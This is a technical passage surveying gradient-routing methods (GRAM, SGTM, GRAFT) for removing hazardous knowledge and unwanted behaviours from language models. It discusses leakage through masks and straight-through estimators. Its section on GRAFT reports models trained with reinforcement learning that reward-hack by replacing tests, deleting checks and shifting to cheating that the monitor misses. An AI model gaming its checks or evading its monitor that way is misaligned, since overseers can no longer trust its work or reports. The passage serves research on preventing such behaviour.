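GRAM adds one small module per sensitive subject to each MLP of a transformer. Roland and colleagues call the data on these subjects auxiliary data, and it becomes forget data when the developer deletes the subject's module. The core is everything else, including the attention layers and the embeddings, so a single decision about updating the core applies to all the shared parameters.

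| Batch | Active in the forward pass | Updated |
|---|---|---|
| General text | The core and, with probability p_cr, one random module | Everything active |
| A labelled auxiliary subject | The core and that subject's module | The module always, the core with probability p_as |
| Unlabelled text | The core and all modules | Everything |

On a labelled auxiliary batch, the core is therefore either frozen or updated in full. To freeze the core, the program runs the forward pass on detached copies of its parameters. The parameters then receive no gradient, but gradients still flow back through the core to modules in earlier layers. Shilov and colleagues instead zero the shared parameters' gradients on every labelled forget batch, which corresponds to a p_as of 0.

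The updates on general text, by contrast, keep a module from disturbing the core's predictions when it is switched on. One test measured this with the compute ratio, the fraction of a baseline's training that gives the same loss. With p_as at 0.3 and p_cr at 0, the core's compute ratio on general stories was 0.98 alone and 0.87 with a module active. The two ratios met at about 0.93 when p_cr was between 0.4 and 0.8. When p_cr was 1, the core relied on having a module present, and its ratio without one fell to 0.79.

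In their main experiments, Roland and colleagues set p_as to 0.3 for a 26-million-parameter model trained on children's stories and to 0.5 for realistic text. Removal came close to data filtering in both cases. They also varied p_as from 0 to 1 on the stories, with three random seeds and p_cr fixed at 0.5. The table shows the results at 0 and 1, along with the main result at 0.3, which used the same p_cr.

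| Training | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Topics removed, after fine-tuning on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM, p_as = 0 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| GRAM, p_as = 0.3 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| GRAM, p_as = 1 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |

All the scores are compute ratios, so lower is better in the last two columns. Letting forget data update the core caused leakage. From p_as = 0 to p_as = 1, the score rose by 0.20 on removed topics and by 0.07 on general stories, so a generally better core is unlikely to explain the whole increase. At p_as = 1, fine-tuning on 128 passages from each removed topic brought the model almost back to the baseline.

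At p_as = 0.3, the score on removed topics had risen about 40% of the way from its lowest value to its highest, and the score on general stories about halfway. These scores don't suggest a threshold below which updates are harmless. Raising p_as improves the core and performance on the topics kept, but it also leaves the model with more capability on the topics removed.

GRAM's close match with filtering at a p_as of 0.3 is weaker evidence against leakage than it looks. With p_as at 0, GRAM scored 0.69 on removed topics, well below filtering's 0.78, but it was also worse on general stories. One reason may be that its core MLP was about 9% narrower than the filtered model's. Raising p_as to 0.3 brought the score on removed topics up to filtering's level, so some leakage may have made up for the weaker core. GRAM with p_as at 0 is the fairest baseline for measuring the effect of p_as.

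### Realistic text and larger models

For the realistic experiments, Roland and colleagues trained an 800-million-parameter model on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. With p_as at 0.5, the ablated model scored about the same as filtered models on general text and the removed subjects, and resisted fine-tuning about as well.

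They then trained models at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with auxiliary data at 1% of the general data. GRAM stayed close to filtering at every size, and for both methods the compute ratio on removed subjects fell as the models grew. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models mostly learn general features of language, which transfer to every subject, while larger ones gain more from subject-specific text. But the ratio is relative to a baseline of the same size, and they note that larger models still predicted the removed subjects better in absolute terms.

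The two largest sizes had only one run each. The 5-billion-parameter run, unlike the others, mixed general and auxiliary text within each optimizer step. That made GRAM look unusually good on the subject it kept but probably had little effect on removal. In a single-seed test at 200 million parameters, the same change raised the score on kept subjects from 0.75 to 1.11, while the score on removed subjects only moved from 0.70 to 0.69.

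Removal worked slightly less well when there were more removable topics. On the children's stories, with p_as at 0.3, the researchers increased the number of removable topics from 4 to 20 while holding their total share of the data at 20%. Scores on removed topics rose within a range of about 0.65 to 0.74, and scores on general stories stayed near 0.88. Nobody has published a sweep of p_as at larger sizes, so how much harm setting it to 0.5 would do there is unknown. Anthropic, which collaborated on GRAM, has not applied GRAM to any production model.

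### Forget updates at full strength

Some experiments always let forget data update the shared part, so only other pressures limit leakage. Cloud and colleagues tried this with their handwritten-digit autoencoder. In the main version, the half of the code meant for the digits 5–9 received no gradient from 0–4. In the variant, they let that half receive gradients from all ten digits and raised the penalty on large values in it from 0.003 to 0.02. The new decoder's error on 0–4 fell from 0.32 to 0.23, which means more leakage. The stronger penalty kept the halves partly separate, but it also made the code worse at encoding 5–9, where the error rose from 0.08 to 0.13.

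Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, studied a case where full-strength updates have a clearer benefit. They wanted a language model to learn from repeated documents without memorizing them word for word. They trained a model on 20,000 stories that appeared once and 100 stories repeated 128 times. When hard masks confined the repeated stories to one group of neurons and the other stories to another, the model predicted new stories much worse than an ordinary model, even before they deleted anything. The masks had kept the general neurons from learning the useful part of the repeated text as well as the memorized part.

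Their alternative lets every story update a shared 70% of the MLP neurons. The other 30% form a pool of "sinks", and each story always switches on the same subset of them. After the researchers deleted the sinks, the model predicted new stories about as well as an ordinary model. Its loss on the repeated stories rose from near 0 to roughly 66% of the loss of a model that had not memorized them. In models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, deleting the sinks closed at least half the gap between loss on memorized text and loss on new text.

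Ghosal and colleagues explain this partial success by interference. Memorizing a story's exact words does little to help predict other stories, so training on those stories tends to erase the words from the shared neurons. The story's own sinks are inactive on most other stories, so the memorized text stays there. In the one-parameter model, retain data strongly counteracts the memorization of text, but it counteracts the learning of facts about viruses much less, because other virology papers reinforce those facts. Full-strength updates are therefore easier to justify for removing exact wording than for removing knowledge of a subject.

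### Is a random update the same as a small one?

No published experiment appears to compare a shared-parameter weight of 0 with a constant fraction such as 0.1 in otherwise identical models. The p_as sweep comes closest, but it gives each forget batch a weight of either 0 or 1. Its results apply to constant fractions only if a full update on 30% of forget batches has about the same effect as an update at weight 0.3 on all of them.

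Under plain gradient descent, a constant weight p is nearly equivalent to a random mask that lets each update through with probability p. With learning rate η and a forget loss of curvature h, the constant weight multiplies the remaining error by 1 − ηph at every step. The random mask multiplies it by 1 − ηh with probability p and otherwise leaves it unchanged, so the average factor is also 1 − ηph. With η = 0.1, h = 1 and p = 0.3, the constant weight leaves 4.8% of the error after 100 steps. Random masks leave the same amount on average, and most runs leave between 1.6% and 11%.

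The randomness has a small effect of its own. Joo, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *On Surprising Effectiveness of Masking Updates in Adaptive Optimizers*, derive it for a mask that skips updates at random and enlarges the rest to keep the average unchanged. If Δ is the constant step and H the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, the expected loss after a random step is higher by about

$$\frac{1-p}{2p}\,\Delta^{\top} H\,\Delta$$

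The penalty is largest in directions where the loss curves steeply, and Joo and colleagues argue that it steers training towards flatter regions. Their models still learned when updates were skipped. They pretrained a 130-million-parameter model while discarding a random half of the updates and doubling the others. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 21.8, compared with 22.6 for a model trained with the same optimizer without skipping.

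Under Adam, a random mask and a constant fraction can differ greatly. For p = 0.3, the table gives the movement caused by forget data as a share of the movement at weight 1.

| Treatment of forget gradients | No retain gradient reaches the parameter | Retain gradients are much larger |
|---|---|---|
| Constant weight of 0.3 | About 1 | About 0.3 |
| Random mask, with the optimizer skipped on masked batches | About 0.3 | About 0.3 |
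| Random mask, with zeros passed to the optimizer | About 0.55 | About 0.3 |

Adam cancels a constant factor on a parameter's whole gradient, which gives the 1 in the first row. Skipping the optimizer on 70% of the batches avoids this, because the parameter still takes normal steps on the other 30%. If the optimizer receives zeros on the 70% instead, its average gradient and average squared gradient both fall to 0.3 of their usual values. Adam divides the first by the square root of the second, which gives 0.3/√0.3, or about 0.55.

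General text dominates GRAM's training data, so the right-hand column should describe most of the core. The left-hand column matters for parameters that general text rarely updates, such as the input embedding of a technical term found almost only in virology papers. For these parameters, a constant factor of 0.3 would probably leak more than GRAM does at p_as = 0.3.

Random masks and constant fractions also differ in how they spread leakage over documents. In a single pass over the data, a constant weight of 0.3 lets the core learn a little from every forget document, while a random mask lets it learn normally from about 30% of them and nothing from the rest. If one document contains a complete dangerous procedure, the random mask has a 30% chance of exposing the core to it at full strength. Repeating the document raises this chance. At p_as = 0.5, a document that appears three times has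 only a one in eight chance of never updating the core.

### Fractions for uncertain labels

GRAM's results with missing labels suggest that when labels are uncertain, letting documents fully update the shared parameters can work well, provided that a removable module takes part in the forward pass. A developer could instead use fractional weights, such as 0.5 for a document that a classifier gives a 50% chance of being forget data.

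Roland and colleagues removed half of the labels from the training data of a 400-million-parameter model. For filtering, they treated unlabelled text as general text. For GRAM, they let unlabelled text activate and update the core and every module, with no masking. After ablation, GRAM's compute ratio was 0.60 on the removed subjects and 0.96 on general text, compared with 0.85 and 0.99 for filtering. To get good performance, they had to shrink the core MLP to 95% of the baseline's width and each module to 1.25%.

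GRAM's core trained on more forget text than the filtered model. Both learned from all the unlabelled forget text, and the core also learned from about half of the labelled batches. But the filtered model had nowhere else to store the capability. In the two-parameter model, a filtered w eventually reaches 1 because nothing opposes the unlabelled forget data. With a removable u and equal amounts of labelled and unlabelled text, w moves 0.75 units for every unit that u moves, so w ends at about 0.43.

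Absorption could widen the gap further. Cloud and colleagues describe it in three steps. Training on labelled text first builds useful features in the removable part. Those features then help to predict similar unlabelled text, which lowers the error on it. The lower error shrinks the gradients, so training pushes the shared parameters less towards learning the same features. DEMix, a method that runs only one expert module per layer on each input, lacks the second step. In the children's-story experiment, deleting its forget expert raised forget loss only when every forget story had a label. Roland and colleagues also credit absorption for GRAM's result but have not tested that explanation directly.

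A weight based on a classifier's confidence treats documents with the same rating alike, whatever their content. Suppose that half of the documents rated 50% likely to be virology are virology and half are ordinary biology. At a weight of 0.5, the two-parameter model stores a third of what it learns from either kind in the shared parameter. Deleting the module then removes two thirds of the biology too, unless other documents teach the same biology. Absorption does depend on content, so a module that already predicts virology should absorb more of the virology than of the biology.

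Fractional weights make more sense when the content belongs in both forget and retain data. "Bird" is a useful word in stories with or without trees, and the model learns it from retain stories anyway. A weight of 0.27 lets the original neurons also learn something from its use in forget stories, and any association with trees that leaks in does little harm. For a rare and dangerous detail that never appears in retain data, the same weight mostly delays when those neurons learn it.

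How well absorption works also depends on which labels are wrong. Ghosal and colleagues found that their sinks still isolated memorized stories when up to 10% of repetitions carried the wrong identifier, but worked less well at 50%. Those errors were random, and GRAM's training data was also missing labels at random. A real classifier is more likely to miss documents with unusual vocabulary or an indirect style, and a module trained on the labelled examples would also predict those documents worst. Roland and colleagues list such non-random errors among their open questions.

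## Why do hard gradient masks still leak?

A hard mask multiplies gradients by 0 so that they don't update the shared parameters, but only for the examples and connections that the developer masks. Forget data can still update those parameters if a connection is left unmasked or if nobody labelled the data. The shared parameters can also learn something from the retain data that is useful for the forget data. How much a hard mask leaks therefore depends on where in each layer the mask sits and on which examples lack labels.

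### The path around an activation mask

In each MLP of a transformer, a first matrix W₁ turns the incoming activations x into the values h of a few thousand hidden neurons. A second matrix W₂, the down-projection, turns those values into the layer's output y:

$$h = \varphi(xW_1 + b_1), \qquad y = hW_2 + b_2$$

Here φ is a simple nonlinear function, and b₁ and b₂ are biases. Let δ be the gradient of the loss with respect to y, and let w_j be the row of W₂ that carries the output of neuron j. Backpropagation then computes

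$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_j} = w_j \cdot \delta, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j} = h_j\,\delta$$

Suppose neuron j is shared and the text is forget data. An activation mask sets the first gradient to 0, so the neuron's weights in W₁, which get their gradient through it, don't change. But the second gradient depends only on δ and how strongly the neuron fired, and the mask changes neither. If h_j is 2 and δ is (0.5, −0.1), w_j receives a gradient of (1, −0.2) and the bias b₂ receives δ, with or without the mask.

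Forget data can't directly change when a shared neuron fires, but it can change what the neuron adds to the output. For example, if retain data has trained a neuron to respond to medical words, training on virology papers could make that neuron raise the probability of a virus's name. Attention layers have the same gap because each head's output passes through an output projection, W_O, that comes after the mask.

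SGTM (Shilov et al.) closes this gap by zeroing the gradients of the shared parameters. The table shows how labelled forget data affects the parameters of one transformer block.

| Parameters | Mask on activation gradients | Mask on parameter gradients (SGTM) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared neurons' weights in W₁ | No update | No update |
| Shared neurons' rows of W₂, and its bias | Full update | No update |
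| Shared attention heads' input weights | No update | No update |
| Shared heads' rows of W_O, and its bias | Full update | No update |
| Removable neurons and heads | Update from an altered gradient | Ordinary update |

The last row matters because an activation mask also stops gradients from reaching earlier layers through the masked neurons. Suppose a removable neuron in layer 2 has a gradient of 0.3 from its direct effect on the loss and −0.2 from its effect through shared neurons in layer 5. The correct total is 0.1, which is what SGTM gives the neuron. If an activation mask blocks the path through layer 5, the neuron receives 0.3 instead, and its update under plain gradient descent is three times too large.

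Shilov and colleagues compared the two approaches on Wikipedia, with biology as the forget data. With activation-gradient masks, the model's final loss on both biology and other subjects was about what a filtered model reached after 20% of its training. On the English and Spanish stories, SGTM had lower loss on English and higher loss on Spanish than activation-gradient masking at every labelling rate they tried. Activation-gradient masking also left some layers unmasked, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the down-projections.

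A cleaner test is a variant of SGTM that lets forget data update the output projections W₂ and W_O and their biases, but masks everything else as SGTM does. Its final loss on retain data was lower than SGTM's, but at equal retain loss it removed less biology knowledge than SGTM or either version of filtering, so the unmasked projections do leak. A second variant also left the rest of the attention layer unmasked, which makes it resemble the memorization sinks of Ghosal and colleagues, and it showed the same pattern.

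### What full masking costs

When every path is masked, labelled biology text can train only a small part of the network. In the Wikipedia model, the removable part is 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer and one of the 32 attention heads. Before ablation, the model had a compute penalty of 85% on biology, meaning an ordinary model would match it with 15% of the training compute. If a developer wanted to give vetted biologists the complete model and everyone else the ablated one, the complete model would be of little use to the biologists.

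Shilov and colleagues therefore also trained a relaxed version, in which forget data could update the down-projections and the embeddings (the vectors that represent each token). Before ablation, its penalty was 30% on biology and 3% on medicine, chemistry and environmental science, and it did 1% better than the baseline on general knowledge. After ablation, its biology penalty was 88%, compared with 99% under full masking and 95% for filtering. An ordinary model could therefore match the relaxed model's remaining biology performance with 12% of the baseline's compute, compared with 1% for full masking.

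The two versions differ in more than their masks. The relaxed version had four times as many removable neurons per layer, which probably explains part of its better performance on biology before ablation. The versions also differed in how often they trained on retain data with the removable part switched off. The extra leakage after ablation is consistent with the open paths, but the experiment doesn't show how much each path contributed.

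In the Spanish experiments, even the main version of SGTM left the embeddings unmasked, because Spanish stories contain many tokens that never appear in English ones. Those models use the same embedding matrix for input and output, so Spanish text updated both the input and output layers at full strength. The leakage of about 0.007 reported for the largest model therefore includes whatever the embeddings learned from labelled Spanish, so leaving parameters unmasked evidently doesn't have to cause much leakage.

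### Leakage without a forget gradient

Blocking the gradient from forget data doesn't stop shared parameters from learning general features that also work on forget data. Cloud and colleagues saw this in their autoencoder, in which one half of the code was meant for the digits 0–4 and the other for 5–9. They penalized large code values and correlation between the two halves. The table shows how well a new decoder could reconstruct each group from the half meant for 5–9. Successful separation would give a high error on 0–4 and a low error on 5–9.

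| Training | Error on 0–4 | Error on 5–9 |
|---|---|---|
| Routing with both penalties | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Routing without the correlation penalty | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Routing without penalties | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Routing without penalties, separate decoder for each group | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Both penalties without routing | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Neither | 0.08 | 0.09 |

Routing alone never separated the digits. With one shared decoder, the half of the code meant for 5–9 held too little information to reconstruct either 0–4 or 5–9. With separate decoders, that half held enough to reconstruct both groups, even though the mask had blocked the gradient from 0–4 there throughout training.

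The second result has two likely causes. The mask acted only on the encoder's 32 outputs, so the digits 0–4 still trained the encoder's earlier layers through the other half of the code. The two groups of digits also share strokes, so features learned from 5–9 work on 0–4 too. The penalty on large values discourages storing features that aren't useful for 5–9, which is probably why it helps.

That result may be specific to handwritten digits, where Cloud and colleagues call the separation "unnatural". They also split an image classifier's features between two sets of 50 classes. Their brief checks suggested that routing caused most of the separation in that experiment and that the penalty only strengthened it. Routing also appears to have caused a significant drop in validation accuracy.

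A frozen parameter can also have a different effect when its inputs change. *GRIP* (2026) studies unlearning in a mixture-of-experts model, in which routers choose which groups of neurons, called experts, process each token. Freezing the routers' weights while training the experts to remove cybersecurity knowledge left accuracy on retain data at 0.32, about the same as with unconstrained routers (0.35) and half that of the proposed method (0.65). Updating the experts had changed the activations that reached later routers, so those routers selected different experts even though their weights hadn't changed. The experiment shows that masking a parameter's gradient doesn't keep its effect constant, though it measured damage to retained abilities rather than leakage.

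In SGTM, ablation erases changes to the removable part, but those changes can influence the shared parameters during training. Even with every label correct, 75% of the English stories trained the network with the removable part switched on. Anything that part had learned from Spanish could affect the loss on those stories, and therefore the gradients of the shared parameters. Nobody has measured this effect separately.

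Information can also leak through batch normalization, which keeps running averages of activations and updates them during the forward pass, where a gradient mask has no effect. *Forget the Data, Keep the Capability* (2026) points this out for a retrieval system that can switch between a full mode and one without the forgotten identities. In that system, the averages are in classification heads that retrieval doesn't use, so they don't affect its results. Most language models use normalization layers without running averages, so they avoid this problem.

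A gradient mask can't remove knowledge that the shared parameters already hold. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applied SGTM's masking rule to a pretrained mixture-of-experts model with added experts for hazardous knowledge. After the researchers deleted those experts, the model still scored 68.4% on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge on which guessing gives 25%. The mask had kept new forget data from updating the original experts, but they retained what they had learned in pretraining. The paper's full method, which adds losses and activation masks to push existing knowledge out of the original experts, left less hazardous knowledge than masking alone.

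### Forget data that nobody labelled

SGTM applies no mask to text without a label, so unlabelled forget data updates the shared parameters at full strength. Shilov and colleagues measured the resulting leakage in models of 8, 18, 34 and 64 million parameters. In the largest model, with up to 40% of the Spanish text unlabelled, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02, on a scale where filtering would score 1. Smaller models leaked more at every labelling rate.

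The leakage ratio falls as models grow, which is encouraging, but it measures leakage as a share of the unlabelled text, and larger models also trained on more text. The largest model took about eight times as many training steps as the smallest, so it would leak fewer tokens in total only if its ratio were less than an eighth as high. At 40% unlabelled, a leakage of 0.02 would equal normal training on 5.7 million Spanish tokens. The researchers cite work on data poisoning in which the number of malicious documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. If a dangerous capability behaves the same way, the total amount leaked matters more than the ratio.

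The removable part also stayed at 64 neurons per layer and one attention head, so it made up a smaller share of the larger models. This makes the result more impressive in one respect, because a shrinking share of the model still captured most of the Spanish. But model size, amount of data and the removable share all changed at once, so the experiment doesn't show which of them reduced leakage.

Classifiers also make the opposite mistake and label harmless text as forget data. To study both errors, Shilov and colleagues trained models with different combinations of the share of Spanish correctly labelled and the share of English mislabelled. When some Spanish went unlabelled, SGTM generally had higher Spanish loss than filtering. Its advantage was greatest when the classifier caught between 40% and 80% of the Spanish. When all the Spanish was labelled, filtering could match SGTM.

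SGTM's loss on English was higher than filtering's over most of the grid, and the gap was widest when the classifier was nearly perfect. At 1% unlabelled Spanish, SGTM's English loss was roughly what the filtered model had reached 80% of the way through training. A hard mask is therefore most useful to a developer whose classifier misses a substantial part of the forget data, because with nearly perfect labels, filtering already provides the protection at a lower English loss.

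In the Wikipedia data, labelling errors arose naturally because an article about medicine or geography can contain biology. SGTM's penalty on medicine, chemistry and environmental science was 38%, compared with 7% for filtering out only biology articles and 67% for filtering out those three subjects as well. SGTM kept much of the related knowledge that strict filtering lost, and still ended with higher biology loss than either filter. Trends were similar when the forget data was military history and warfare.

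The relearning test suggests that most of this removal was not superficial. Restoring the capability took 350 fine-tuning steps (92 million tokens) after SGTM, compared with 50 steps (13 million tokens) after the unlearning method RMU. The original training data contained about 137 million biology tokens, so relearning after SGTM took about two thirds as much biology text. RMU had adjusted the MLPs of only three layers in a finished model, so fine-tuning had much less to undo.

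### Is absorption the reason?

Absorption, in which the removable part takes on unlabelled forget data too, is the proposed explanation for the low leakage. The model with one shared parameter w and one removable parameter u shows a simple version of it. If a fraction q of the forget data has no label, w moves q units for every unit that u moves, and w ends at

$$w = \frac{q}{1+q}$$

With 20% of the examples unlabelled, deleting u leaves 17% of the capability. The amount left also depends on the order of the data. If all the labelled examples came first, u would reach 1 on its own and the unlabelled examples would not change w.

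In the Spanish model, however, the shared part has 31 times as many neurons as the removable part. If every neuron contributed equally, unlabelled text would move the shared part 31q units for every unit it moved the removable part, and at q = 0.2 about 86% of the capability would end up in the shared part. The measured leakage is equivalent to the Spanish an ordinary model learns from fewer than a million tokens, which is probably far below 86%, so the removable neurons must have captured much more than their share. This would happen if labelled text had already given them useful features for Spanish.

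Shilov and colleagues trained an SGTM model with every label correct, ran it on single test stories with no masks, and compared gradient sizes in the removable and shared parameters. To allow for the difference in group size, they divided the length of each group's gradient by the length of its parameter vector. Spanish stories produced larger relative gradients in the removable parameters than in the shared ones, and English stories did the reverse. The removable parameters also received much larger gradients from Spanish stories than from English ones.

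The evidence is weaker for the shared parameters, where leakage would occur, because their gradients on Spanish were only slightly smaller than those on English. The researchers suggest that a gradient's direction may matter as well as its size, since a large gradient can change the shared parameters without storing any Spanish in them. A more direct test would measure the shared parameters' gradients on Spanish with the removable part on and then off. If absorption occurs, the gradients should be much smaller when it is on.

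In a 303-million-parameter language model, Cloud and colleagues routed the single token "California" to one dimension of the activations that pass between layers. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that dimension included "Oregon", "Colorado", "Texas" and "Sacramento", none of which they had routed. Routing one word had drawn in related ones, but absorption also requires that the model not learn those words elsewhere, which the experiment doesn't show.

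The other experiment used the grid-walking agent, which had one expert module for each kind of square. When a constant that mixed the experts equally replaced the learned gate, gradient routing made the experts specialize early in training, but on average the specialization faded. The learned gate without gradient routing didn't reliably make the experts specialize either. Labelled examples can therefore make experts specialize, but later unlabelled examples can undo this.

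### A monitor with a blind spot

Missing labels are a bigger problem when they follow a pattern, especially in reinforcement learning, where a model can learn to behave in ways that its monitor misses. Ward and colleagues tested GRAFT in this situation by training Qwen3-8B on puzzles where it had to write an arithmetic expression that used given numbers to reach a target. The model returned a solution and a program to test it, and it earned full reward if the solution passed that test.

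The model could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, deleting the check on how it used the numbers, or substituting an easier puzzle. The monitor flagged every replaced test but no other kind of cheating, so other cheating updated both the removable neurons and the ones meant to be kept. The table shows the percentage of attempts in which the model cheated, on the puzzles and on two other coding tasks used to test how far the cheating spread.

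| Training | Puzzles | HumanEval tasks | LeetCode tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 4.7 | 1.4 | 11.5 |
| No intervention | Most attempts | 29 | 63 |
| Reward penalty for flagged attempts | About 26 | 7 | 39 |
| Preventative steering | Reduced, but still present | 18 | 43 |
| Two sets of neurons without routing, one deleted | About 22 | 3 | 25 |
| GRAFT, removable neurons deleted | 1.6 | 1.2 | 9.9 |

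The reward penalty stopped the model from replacing tests, but the model learned to delete the number check instead. A developer who looked only at the monitor would have concluded that the model no longer cheated. Preventative steering adds a vector to the activations during training that pushes the model towards cheating, then removes it afterwards. This is meant to reduce how much the weights change to produce cheating. The method does not scale down any gradients, and the model still learned to cheat.

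In a version with the same two sets of neurons but no routing, deleting one set still left the model cheating on about 22% of attempts, so GRAFT's 1.6% came from the masks and not from deletion alone. The share of puzzles that the model solved honestly also rose by at least 16 percentage points with GRAFT.

However, the model did little unflagged cheating on these puzzles. With both sets active, it could earn full reward by replacing the test, so discovering the kinds of cheating that the monitor missed would not have raised its reward. Ward and colleagues call this "preempting exploration". It protects the kept neurons by changing which examples the model generates, so it can't happen when a model trains on a fixed set of documents.

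GRAFT's lead over other methods also depends on the task. When the researchers changed the puzzles so that only half allowed cheating, GRAFT worked only as well as inoculation prompting, which adds a request to cheat during training and removes it afterwards.

Six simpler tasks with a 135-million-parameter model were a harder test of the masks. In one, the model answered questions about objects and earned extra reward for adding "indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite" to answers about colour. The monitor did not detect "indeed", and under a reward penalty the model learned to use it consistently. Throughout training on some of the tasks, the GRAFT model kept cheating in ways the monitor did not flag, but deleting the removable neurons eliminated most of this cheating.

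### Routing on a fixed dataset

To test GRAFT on a larger model and multi-step tasks, Ward and colleagues also trained Qwen3-32B on recorded attempts at coding tasks. Half of the attempts contained cheating, and they labelled a random fifth of those. Cheating attempts therefore still made up about 44% of the remaining data, which could update both sets of neurons. They then tested the model on 99 new tasks, with and without a prompt telling it to find a way around the intended solution.

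With that prompt, the GRAFT model cheated on none of the 99 tasks. The untrained model and a model trained only on honest attempts each cheated on about 30%, and the version without routing cheated on about 80%. The GRAFT model's true rate could still be as high as about 3%, and each method had only one training run.

GRAFT's score was also lower than perfect filtering would explain. A model trained only on honest data kept the starting model's tendency to cheat on request, whereas GRAFT removed it. The removable neurons may have pushed the model towards cheating during training, so that honest examples taught the kept neurons to push the other way. Removing the first group would then have left only the push against cheating. In that case, the result would be partly suppression, like the "tug of war" that Cloud and colleagues worried about. A relearning test could help distinguish suppression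 from removal.

One baseline, gradient ascent, multiplies the gradients of labelled cheating by a negative number so that training makes cheating less likely. The researchers tried values from −1 to −4 and reported the best. Without the cheating prompt, models trained with almost every method, including gradient ascent and GRAFT without routing, cheated on fewer than about 5% of tasks. GRAFT without routing also solved more tasks correctly than full GRAFT. Only the test with the prompt gave clear evidence that routing helped.

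Preempted exploration can't explain results on a fixed dataset. That leaves inoculation and absorption, which Ward and colleagues distinguish more sharply than earlier work did. In their usage, inoculation means that the removable neurons already make cheating likely, so unflagged cheating produces smaller gradients everywhere. Absorption means that a smaller share of each update goes to the kept neurons. Only inoculation occurs in the two-parameter model, because unlabelled data always moves w and u equally.

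GRAFT did better than a method that first trains the removable neurons on labelled cheating and then freezes them, so inoculation by fixed neurons doesn't seem to explain everything. This is only indirect evidence for absorption, however. The researchers also measured gradient sizes in their simple tasks and did not find the strong separation that Shilov and colleagues had reported.

### Where routing fails

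The form of the removable part affects whether absorption can occur. Ward and colleagues first tried LoRA adapters, which learn a correction to an existing weight matrix. With two adapters, the layer uses

$$W + \Delta_1 + \Delta_2$$

The loss depends only on the sum of the two corrections, so if both are unrestricted matrices, every unflagged example gives them the same gradient, and neither can take a larger share of the update. Real LoRA adapters are more restricted, but the researchers found that these adapters still separated behaviours less well than added neurons, which have their own hidden values.

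Deleting the removable neurons can also remove useful abilities, because unflagged honest attempts update both sets of neurons. GRAFT therefore spends some of its training with only the kept neurons active. Without this step, performance on the intended task fell to near zero in two of the six simple environments and below the starting model in a third environment. On the number puzzles, the step made no significant difference.

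Routing cannot teach a behaviour that the model never tries. In a harder version of a sorting task, the model earned reward for copying some lists unchanged, and it began to copy every list, even when copying earned nothing. It produced no sorted lists, so training had none to reinforce. A reward penalty did slightly better on this task because it changed what the model tried.

The clearest failure came from the choice of monitor. On an addition task, the original monitor flagged "indeed" and missed the other three filler words. About four fifths of the model's cheating answers contained "indeed" at the start of training, so the monitor caught most of them. When the researchers swapped which answers the monitor could detect, the trained model still cheated about 60% of the time after they deleted the removable neurons. The same swap did little harm on two other tasks, where the monitor still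 caught a substantial share of the cheating.

Random misses did less damage. The researchers also made the monitor overlook detectable cheating at random, and GRAFT often reduced cheating substantially even when the monitor flagged only a tenth of those cases. The GRAFT model cheated less than the reward-penalty model at every detection rate, though it often did worse on the intended task. Roland and colleagues similarly got good results with GRAM on ordinary text when half of the labels were missing at random. A random tenth still includes every kind of cheating that the monitor can recognize, whereas the swapped monitor on the addition task missed the most common kind, so the hard mask never applied to it.

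## What do straight-through estimators show about training with hard masks?

A developer could have the network learn the mask during training instead of relying on labels or a monitor. The network would contain gates that are either open (1) or closed (0), and gradient descent would set them. But gradient descent works by making small adjustments, which aren't possible for a gate limited to 0 and 1.

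Most of the evidence on training such gates comes from quantized networks, whose weights or activations can take only a few values. A binarized network allows just two, such as −1 and +1, so choosing its weights is much like choosing a hard mask. Results about quantized weights are relevant to masks stored in the model, where each gate has one setting for all inputs, while those about quantized activations are relevant to gates that the network computes for each input.

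### Training through a step

Suppose a gate m is 1 when a real number s is at least 0.5, and 0 otherwise. Moving s from 0.60 to 0.61 leaves m at 1, so the loss doesn't change. The derivative of m with respect to s is 0 everywhere except at the threshold, where it doesn't exist. Backpropagation multiplies by this derivative, so the gradient for s is 0 and training never changes it.

The straight-through estimator (STE) replaces the derivative with 1, which gives s the gradient that the loss has with respect to m:

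$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s} \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial m}$$

Geoffrey Hinton proposed the straight-through estimator in a 2012 lecture. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, noted that its gradient estimate is biased. The estimate has the right sign for a single layer of neurons, but not necessarily when the gradient passes back through several layers.

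The number s is called a latent weight. Predictions depend only on m, and s acts as a running total of gradients that determines when m switches. For weights of −1 and +1, training repeats three lines:

```
w = sign(x)                        # the forward pass uses w
g = gradient of the loss at w
x = x - lr * g * (abs(x) <= 1)     # the update changes the latent weight x
```

If the latent weight x starts at 0.03, the gradient stays at 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.01, x falls by 0.005 per step. The binary weight w stays at +1 for six steps and switches to −1 on the seventh. If the program stored only w, each step would take it from 1 to 0.995 and rounding would return it to 1. Jeong, Xin and Yin (2025) point out in *Beyond Discreteness* that training without latent weights therefore gets stuck at any binary setting once the steps are small enough.

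The condition `abs(x) <= 1` is itself a hard gradient mask, because it multiplies the gradient by 0 when x is outside the range from −1 to 1. Under plain gradient descent, a latent weight that leaves this range stops changing, so its sign is fixed. Clipping x back to the range after each step keeps the weight trainable.

### Opposite changes to the two passes

The STE and gradient routing both use the stop-gradient `detach()`:

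```
m = s + (hard(s) - s).detach()                # straight-through estimator
x = mask * act + (1 - mask) * act.detach()    # gradient routing
```

The straight-through estimator (STE) uses the rounded value `hard(s)` in the forward pass but differentiates only `s` in the backward pass. *Improving Discrete Optimisation Via Decoupled Straight-Through Estimator* (2024) describes this as making a discrete decision in the forward pass and pretending in the backward pass that it never happened. Gradient routing, by contrast, leaves the forward pass unchanged and modifies the backward pass.

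| | Straight-through estimator | Gradient routing |
|---|---|---|
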